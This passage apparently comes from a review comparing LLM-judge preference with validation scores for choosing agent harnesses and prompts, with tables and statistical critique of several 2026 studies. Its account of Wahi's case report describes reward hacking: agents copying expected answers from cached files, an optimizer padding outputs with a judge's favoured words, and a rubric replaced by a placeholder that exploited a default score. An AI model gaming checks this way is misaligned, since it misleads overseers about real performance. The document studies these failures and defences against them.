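The same difficulty affects the best-known result for agents. Pan and colleagues tested Retrospective Harness Optimization, in which GPT-5.5 rewrites its own harness and picks among three candidates by comparing their runs with a run of the old harness on ten past tasks. They compared it with Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness, which keeps the harness with the best validation score. Both methods started from the same empty harness and used the same ten tasks and underlying model. The table gives pass rates on 100 other tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks.

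| Method | How it chooses | Agent calls during optimization | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | – | 0 | 59% |
| Retrospective Harness Optimization | Judge's preference | 103 | 78% |
| Meta-Harness, one round | Validation score | 41 | 62% |
| Meta-Harness, ten rounds | Validation score | 320 | 80% |

Pan and colleagues present the one-round version as the comparison with a matched budget. Both methods used three candidates, but Pan and colleagues' method made two and a half times as many agent calls as the one-round version. The ten-round version made about three times as many calls as their method and scored 2 points higher, a difference of two tasks. By Pan and colleagues' count, Lee and colleagues' default settings would take about 1,210 calls.

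The 16-point lead over one round of Meta-Harness is probably too large to be luck in the choice of test tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points if the two results are independent, and smaller if the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks. The lead could still reflect luck in the optimization, since each run writes different candidates. Pan and colleagues report only one optimization run per method and one attempt at each test task, so their results don't show how much a second run would have changed the lead.

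### Diagnosis made most of the difference

One round of Meta-Harness uses ten calls to run the old harness, one to write three candidates and 30 to try them. Retrospective Harness Optimization uses 30 calls to run the old harness three times on each task, ten to work out what went wrong, three to write the candidates, 30 to try them and 30 to compare the results. In Retrospective Harness Optimization, the model that writes the new harness therefore starts with a careful diagnosis of every task, which a single round of Meta-Harness does not provide.

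When Pan and colleagues skipped the diagnosis and gave the writer the raw records of the old runs, the pass rate fell from 78% to 60%, about the same as with one round of Meta-Harness. When candidates were based on poor information, choosing by a judge's preference did no better than choosing by validation score.

Another of the paper's comparisons, with Sleep-time Compute, again shows different results from the same way of choosing. Sleep-time Compute condenses past runs into notes for the agent, a narrower kind of change than new tools and instructions. The paper's version also produced three candidates from the same ten tasks and put them through the same preference step. It reached only 64%, 14 points below Retrospective Harness Optimization, despite making more agent calls.

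The choice of tasks was just as important. The pass rate fell from 78% with ten tasks that were both hard and varied to 64% with ten random tasks, 62% with the ten hardest, and 58% with the ten most varied, which is about where the agent started. Each figure comes from a single run and has a standard error of around 5 points, so the order of the three lower rates means little. Chance in the test tasks is a much less likely explanation for the drop from 78%.

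The agent still improved its own harness substantially without seeing any correct answers. But the experiment doesn't show that choosing by the agent's preferences works better than choosing by validation score, because the two methods were applied to different candidates.

### What the judge's choice added

Pan and colleagues also tested the preference step more directly by running all three candidates, including those the judge had rejected, on each of three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2 consists of command-line tasks, and GAIA-2 consists of office-style tasks in a simulated environment that changes while the agent works.

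| Benchmark | Test tasks | Old harness | Average of three candidates | Judge's choice | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 59% | 79% | 78% | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 59 | 71% | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| GAIA-2 | 100 | 29% | 34% | 37% | 32% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, where the method was most successful, picking one of the three candidates at random would have done slightly better on average than the judge, so the whole improvement came from writing good candidates. On the other two benchmarks, the judge's choice beat the candidates' average by 2 and 3 points, or between one and three tasks.

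The missing candidate's score follows from the other figures. On SWE-Bench Pro it must have solved 85 to 87 of the 100 tasks, so the judge chose a harness that scored about 8 points lower. On Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA-2, the judge picked the best candidate, which led by one task on the first and by three to five on the second.

Pan and colleagues emphasize that the judge never chose the worst candidate. With three candidates on each of three benchmarks, a random choice would avoid the worst candidate every time in 30% of cases and pick the best on at least two benchmarks in 26%. The results are compatible with a judge that is somewhat better than chance and with one that is no better.

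Their claim that even the worst candidate meaningfully improved on the old harness holds for SWE-Bench Pro but not for Terminal-Bench 2. There, the worst candidate scored 71%, the same as the old harness, so choosing it would have brought no improvement.

Some features of the comparison could have biased the judge. It sees the files of both harnesses as well as the two runs, so it could favor a harness for looking thorough. Its instructions cover efficiency as well as correctness, whereas the benchmarks measure only whether the agent succeeds.

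On GAIA-2, the final grading isn't fully independent of the judge either. The benchmark's checker relies partly on a language model, and Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as both that model and the judge. If GPT-5.5 has the same preference in both roles, its choice could look better than it is. The other two benchmarks grade by running tests.

### What labels might have added

Pan and colleagues don't report which harness a validation score would have chosen from these candidates. They could have found out without new agent runs by grading the 30 saved runs on each benchmark, since each candidate had already attempted the ten selection tasks and those tasks come with tests.

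The three candidates on SWE-Bench Pro had a standard deviation of about 6 points. With ten labelled tasks and the error variance from the worked example, the earlier formulas suggest that choosing by validation score would gain about 3 points over the average candidate, while a perfect choice would gain about 5. The labels would therefore probably have helped a little, but a single optimization run could easily have shown the opposite. A 3-point advantage for labels would also be hard to see next to the 18 points that diagnosis added.

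*Test-Time Harness Evolution* (2026) makes a different comparison, between the candidates its judge chose, which solved 25 of 50 tasks, and the best available candidates, which solved 32. The difference of 14 percentage points is an upper estimate of the possible gain from a better way of choosing.

The score of the best candidate picked in hindsight is probably well above what any method could achieve in practice, because that pick partly rewards luck. Suppose three equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task. On a batch of ten tasks, the best of the three will solve about 63% on average. That looks like 13 points of lost performance, although no choice could have done better than 50% on new tasks. Choosing with labels on separate tasks would be a fairer standard, since luck would affect that choice in the same way as the judge's.

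### What a clean test would hold fixed

Wu and colleagues kept the candidates the same and averaged ten runs, but they used more data for selection by labels. Pan and colleagues kept the selection tasks the same when they compared their method with Meta-Harness, but the candidates and budgets differed, and they ran each method only once. Their test of all three candidates used a fixed pool but did not include selection by labels. Each of these gaps would take fairly little effort to close.

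A clean test would start with a pool of candidates created without using either validation scores or a judge's preferences. MIPROv2, one of the optimizers that Hu and Tang tested, writes its instructions in advance, so it could supply such a pool. Every candidate would attempt the same selection tasks once, and the researchers would save the outputs. They would then score those outputs with tests and have a judge compare the same outputs with the candidates' identities hidden. Apart from chance, any difference between the two winners would come from the signal used to choose them.

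The budget is harder to equalize, because labels and judge calls cost different amounts. Giving both methods the same tasks shows which signal carries more information per task. A developer with no labels and thousands of past tasks needs to know whether many judged tasks can replace a few labelled ones. Researchers could answer both questions by varying the number of tasks separately for each method. If more tasks stop improving the judge's choices while they are still worse than those made by validation score, the likely reason is bias in the judge.

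The candidates should also be about as close in quality as those developers choose among. Reporting the test scores of all the candidates, as Pan and colleagues did in part, lets readers see how much choosing well could have improved the result.

Repeating the comparison across separate pools matters most and takes the most resources. Suppose choosing by labels is better by 2 points on average, but the difference varies between pools with a standard deviation of 4 points. A study would then need about 31 separate pools for an 80% chance of detecting the average difference at the usual 5% level. Pan and colleagues had three pools, one for each benchmark. Wu and colleagues had ten for each task, but all ten drew on the same questions.

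Each winner would also need a test set of several hundred tasks. Testing at this scale is practical for prompts that answer short questions, but not for agents that work for several minutes on each task, which helps explain why there is much less evidence about harnesses than about prompts.

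## Reports from use and ways to combine the two signals

In a working system, the labels, the scoring code and the judge can all fail. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will then build on the error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops to rewrite prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment.

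### Failures in a working system

Wahi had ten sets of cases. Most compared the agent's decisions with those of human contract reviewers, and some relied on an LLM judge to decide whether free-form work met a written expectation. Wahi sorts the failures into four classes:

- Judge bias. A judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live credentials and silently discarded errors, and it described the error handling as defensive. For a service that leaked memory until it crashed, the judge scored robustness at 4 and an expert scored it at 1.
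- Harness and metric failures. A scoring script crashed on correct answers because a new prompt had changed their format. A threshold on word overlap rejected correct quotations that left out boilerplate.
- Ground-truth errors. A bug in importing the reviewers' decisions marked some violations as compliant. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from an agent's prompt, because following them had produced "wrong" answers.
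- Reward hacking. Agents with access to files found cached results and copied out the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and tools.

Only the first class is purely the judge's fault. Bad labels, faulty scoring code and leaked answers would damage a choice by validation score just as much. One case of reward hacking did exploit a judge. An optimizer made an agent pad its explanations with the judge's favoured vocabulary, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% although the agent was no better at finding defects. (Wahi counts eleven failures in all, but the list has twelve.)

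In one case, an optimizer was revising a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings, and it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned ordinary prose, and the program that read its output silently filled in a 3 for every missing rating. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimizer kept the broken prompt until a person noticed.

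The prompt was promoted on its validation score, which was measured against reference labels. The error came from the harness, though it looks like a case of an untrustworthy judge. A rule that counted unreadable output as a failure would have prevented it.

Wahi also tried to fix the judge by rewriting its rubric over four rounds, adding tighter definitions, score caps for known defects and instructions to verify its reasoning. The judge exactly matched the reference ratings on 23 to 25 of 54 repositories in those rounds, compared with 25 at the start. In the next round, Wahi kept the rubric the same but had the judge write its reasons before its score. Exact matches rose to 28, and the average error was 0.57, down from 0.67 at the start.

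Wahi concludes that constraints on a judge's output work where advice in a rubric doesn't. The evidence is thin, with only three more matches than at the start. Engineers rated just 15 of the 54 repositories, and the reference ratings for the other 39 came from a model Wahi had tuned to imitate them. But the conclusion fits the SAGE tests, in which most judges became less stable when they gave a verdict without an explanation.

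Tuning a judge on a few labels also produces a winner's curse: the chosen prompt tends to do better on those labels than on new ones. One prompt matched the engineers on 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning but only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are among the 54, as seems likely, it matched them on about 41% of the other 39.

This is one author's case report. All the models came from one family, each result came from a single run, and most sets had fewer than 20 cases. Wahi would defend only one run as a real improvement. In that run, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for selection and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but as Wahi says, it can't show how common each one is.

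Scale AI uses LLM judges to compare two agents that differ in one respect. Its *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that the metrics from an identical test could change by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. As with the variation between Hu and Tang's runs, testing both versions in the same session is an easy precaution.

### When a noisy judge is good enough

Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, argues on the blog of TensorZero, a company that builds tools for AI developers, that even a judge with many errors on single outputs can help to choose between agents. Mishler treats each score as the true score plus an error. Averaged over many outputs, this gives

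measured gap = true gap + (average error on A − average error on B)

As in the earlier models of judging, random errors average out and a bias common to both candidates cancels. The choice is therefore safe as long as the errors do not favour the worse candidate by more than the better one's true lead, which is 5 points in the running example.

Mishler tested evaluators on five tasks. Each task had 25 versions of an agent, each run 50 times, and a program that measured real success. The last column of the table gives the share of all 300 pairs of versions in which the evaluator's average favoured the better one.

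| Task | Correlation on single outputs | Correlation of averages | Better version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating a grid | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Extracting named entities | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Extracting data from NDAs | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

Averaging clearly helps, but these evaluators were built with labels. A language model with access to a training set wrote them and was told to match the known measure of success as closely as possible. The versions also differed in both model and prompt, so many pairs were probably easier to separate than two edits of one prompt.

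Even so, the evaluators chose the worse version in more than a third of pairs on two of the tasks. With only 50 runs per version, the results don't show whether noise or bias was responsible. Mishler's argument is mathematically sound, but the developer needs some outside evidence, such as labels or tests, to find out whether the condition holds.

### Letting fixed checks overrule the judge

The simplest way to add outside evidence is a veto. Wahi's later system accepts a change to a prompt only after three steps.

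1. A program checks that the change is small, that the new prompt still parses and keeps its output format, and that it doesn't tell the agent to read files or run commands.
2. An LLM judge reads the change and decides, among other things, whether it would help on unseen cases or merely memorizes the known ones.
3. The system runs on the cases used for selection, and the program reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

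The judge can reject a change that passed the first step, but it can't approve one that failed. Wahi also includes an impossible case in each set, so that a perfect score prompts a search for leaked answers.

Wahi counts 13 times in about 50 rounds when fixed checks stopped or reversed a change. In six of these, the judge had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total of 13 is slightly too high because it includes the placeholder rubric, which Wahi says only a human audit caught.

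A labelled set that is too small to choose well by itself can still be an effective veto. Suppose A is in use in the running example, and a biased judge always prefers B. Without a veto, B replaces A every time. If B also has to beat A on 50 labelled tasks, it replaces A only about 20% of the time, or 29% if the developer accepts ties, as Wahi does. But when B is in use and A is the candidate, the same veto blocks a real improvement about 29% of the time, or 20% if the developer accepts ties.

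A check on format alone would not give this protection, because A and B would both pass it. Such a check can rule out a very bad system, but it can't decide between two that are close.

An LLM judge rarely uses enough tokens to justify leaving it out. In one run of 100 cases, the models that diagnosed failures, wrote the change and reviewed it used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million. The judge is most useful for assessing what can't be learned from running the cases, such as whether a new rule reflects real policy or a quirk of the test set.

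Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested a veto on the related problem of choosing one answer to each question from a fixed pool of four. On questions with supporting documents, their rule keeps the majority answer by default. It switches to the judge's choice only if that choice appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer doesn't. If neither appears, the rule can use a new answer that a model derives separately, as long as that answer appears word for word in the documents.

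| Method | Maths, 500 questions | Documents, 300 questions | Final check, 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 277 correct | 46 | 4 |
| Majority answer | 279 | 46 | 6 |
| Judge's choice | 284 | 47 | 3 |
| Evidence rule | 291 | 52 | 8 |

For the final check, the researchers fixed the rule in advance and tested it on 30 new document questions. The judge did worst. The evidence rule did best and never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one, but it got only two more questions right than the majority answer, which could easily be luck in such a small test.

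Zhang, Goel and Ahmad show that checking answers against evidence can help, but they don't isolate the effect of limiting what the judge could overrule, which they credit for the entire improvement. Their rule for maths doesn't use the judge's preference. It returns the newly derived answer if there is a usable one and the majority answer otherwise. In the final check, four of the eight departures from the majority were also new answers. Their method also chooses among answers rather than systems.

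### Correcting a judge with a few labels

A veto uses labels to stop a bad choice. Labels can also measure the judge's average error, which the developer then subtracts. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate for a judge that marks each output right or wrong:

corrected accuracy = judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − (judge's pass rate − true accuracy on labelled outputs)

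Suppose the earlier judge, which passes 85% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, instead passes 23% of B's wrong answers. This higher rate is just enough to put B ahead. Suppose also that the developer has 5,000 unlabelled outputs from each candidate and 200 labelled ones, and that the samples happen to match the true rates.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, 5,000 unlabelled outputs | 57.0% | 57.1% |
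| Judge's pass rate, 200 labelled outputs | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| True accuracy, same 200 outputs | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Judge's average error | −3.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Corrected accuracy | 60.0% | 55.1% |

The correction restores the right order. It is unbiased however bad the judge is, so bias no longer limits how useful the judge can be. The remaining noise comes partly from the judge's pass rate, which a large unlabelled sample makes precise, and partly from estimating the judge's error on only 200 labels. For A, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 points from the labels alone.

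Choosing between A and B requires the difference between them, and there the correction can backfire. A and B usually succeed or fail on the same tasks, so comparing their labels on those tasks is already fairly precise. The judge makes separate mistakes about each, and the correction brings in both sets. One remedy is to give the judge a weight w:

corrected gap = labelled gap + w × (judge's gap on unlabelled tasks − judge's gap on labelled tasks)

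With w at 1 this is the full correction, and with w at 0 it ignores the judge. If both candidates attempt the same tasks, and the judge's mistakes about A and B are independent once it is known which answers are correct, the chances of choosing A are roughly these:

| Method | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 tasks | 45% |
| 200 labelled tasks alone | 92% |
| Labels with the full correction | 89% |
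| Labels with the judge weighted at 0.4 | 95% |

With the judge at its best weight, 200 labels are about as informative as 270 labels without the judge. The gain is useful but modest, given that it takes 5,000 extra tasks. In practice, the developer would have to estimate the weight from the labelled tasks, which would reduce the gain slightly.

Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction of this kind can save more than half the labels. The reason is easiest to see with unlimited judged outputs and the best weight, when the share of labels saved equals the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

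Suppose a system is right on 90% of tasks and the judge grades 90% of its answers correctly. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the system does. In the best case, it catches every wrong answer, and all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones. The squared correlation between its grades and the correct grades is then 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. If half its mistakes are on right answers and half on wrong ones, it saves only 20%.

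The limit matters most when developers use the best available model both to run the candidates and to judge them. It doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the candidates because checking an answer is easier than producing it.

### Having a model write the tests

A developer without labels can ask a model to write tests instead of giving verdicts. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harness Pro* to improve agent harnesses, partly because they found that judges that read an agent's run too readily accepted flawed work.

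1. The original harness attempts every training and validation task. For each task, a model reads the description and this attempt, then writes tests. The tests never change afterwards.
2. Other models diagnose repeated runs on ten training tasks and write new harnesses, some aimed at lower cost and some at better performance.
3. Each candidate attempts every validation task once, and the tests score the result.
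4. A program discards candidates that score below the original harness, and any that another candidate beats on cost or pass rate without being worse on the other. It keeps up to three and repeats the process.

This makes it a choice by validation score again, but with an imperfect answer key. Its advantages over a judge's preference are that tests don't favor long or well-formatted answers and that every candidate faces the same standard. However, the same model may misread a task both when it writes the tests and when it attempts the task, and answers based on that misreading will then pass.

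In a preliminary experiment, the generated tests caught 83.3% of failed attempts, while a judge caught 41.7%. These percentages could come from as few as 12 failures, and they don't count good solutions that a test wrongly rejects. When Pan, Feng and colleagues removed the test-writing model from the full method, final pass rates fell by 3.4 to 10.0 points across two benchmarks and three budget levels. This large drop isn't due to selection alone, because the test results also informed the diagnoses, and removing them changed which candidates the method produced.

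They also compared their method with Retrospective Harness Optimization, which chooses by a judge's preference. With GPT-5.5, their best-performing harness passed 80.8% of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, compared with 76.3% for the judge-based method, and 80.7% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 80.0%. Those leads amount to fewer than three tasks and less than one task, respectively. The saving was clearer, with the average cost per task 34% lower on Terminal-Bench 2 and 26% lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Running the judge-based method for as many rounds didn't raise its pass rates on these two benchmarks.

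### Choosing which candidates to run

All these combinations assume that the developer has the resources to run every candidate. When a candidate is a machine learning experiment that takes hours, a judge can be more useful before the run than after it. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Research Preference Models* with an agent that improves machine learning code by repeatedly editing its best solution so far.

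At each step the agent writes 15 possible edits. A model that sees earlier solutions and their scores compares the edits in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. Validation scores still determine which solution to build on and which to submit. In a second version, an agent first spends up to five minutes on small pilot experiments, which give the model measured results to compare. The researchers tested both versions on 20 tasks, with ten 24-hour runs on each. A score of 1 equals the best result published by the time the benchmark came out.

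| How the agent picked one edit of 15 | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Model reads plans and code | 0.711 |
| Model also sees pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Run all 15 and keep the best validation score | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper bound because it doesn't count the time spent running the other 14 edits. Reading the code gave about 40% of the possible gain over random choice, and pilot experiments raised that to about 70%. Both versions reached the random version's final score in about 15 hours. The statistical evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. On a random task, a run with either version beat a run without it about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50%.

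Three frontier models that only read the code each picked the more promising solution in 65–67% of 1,000 pairs of earlier solutions. Combining the reasoning of all three raised accuracy to 69%. With five minutes of pilot experiments, GPT-5 alone reached 79%. The pilot experiments improved accuracy much more than combining the models did, although the test left out pairs with nearly equal scores.

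Foster and colleagues then had the model pick the final solution after the candidates had run, using their code and validation scores. Even GPT-5 didn't beat the simple rule of taking the highest validation score, and the model fell further behind as they expanded the choice from the top two solutions to the top ten. The comparison is fair in that both methods chose from the same candidates, but the rule had an advantage because these runs used AIRA2's fixed, hidden scoring, which makes validation scores unusually trustworthy.

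### Adding a second measure to validation accuracy

A validation score is less trustworthy when the validation tasks are too narrow. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *RECURSE*, where the candidates are checkpoints of a judge, a model that learns to grade answers against a rubric. During training, a copy of the same model checks the judge's reasoning and scores it from 0 to 4, and that score is the only reward. If the checker becomes unreliable, training pushes the judge in the wrong direction.

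To decide when to stop, they used 100 prompts with human-verified grades. They measured the judge's accuracy and the checker's error, which is the average gap between its score and the score the judge deserved, divided by 4. They then combined the two:

combined score = (accuracy + 2 × (1 − checker error)) / 3

The checker counts double because training depends on the difference between two of its scores, and each score can be wrong. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues call the second term ranking fidelity, but it measures the size of the checker's errors, not the order of its scores. A checker that scored everything one point too high would rank everything correctly and still be penalized.

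They compared ways of choosing a checkpoint by regret, the average shortfall from the best checkpoint on each of four other benchmarks.

| Checkpoint chosen by | Qwen 9B: step | Regret | Gemma: step | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 130 | 1.20 points | 160 | 0.49 points |
| Accuracy alone | 180 | 5.41 | 160 | 0.49 |
| Correlation of checker scores with true scores | 200 | 5.51 | 110 | 1.23 |
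| Last checkpoint | 200 | 5.51 | 200 | 0.95 |

With Qwen, accuracy on the 100 validation prompts rose from 73.7% at step 130 to 75.9% at step 200, while accuracy on medical answers fell from 85.9% to 82.9%. The validation prompts resembled the training data, so more prompts of the same kind would probably not have revealed the decline. The checker's error did reveal it, since it started to rise after step 130.

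The evidence is one clear win and one tie, from one training run per model. The size of the win depends heavily on a single benchmark. Between steps 130 and 200, the judge's correlation with human ratings of summaries fell from 0.441 to 0.345, which counts as 9.6 points in the average, while scores on the other three benchmarks fell by 1.3 to 3.2 points. For both models, selecting by the correlation, the measure closest to a true ranking check, gave worse checkpoints than selecting by the combined score.
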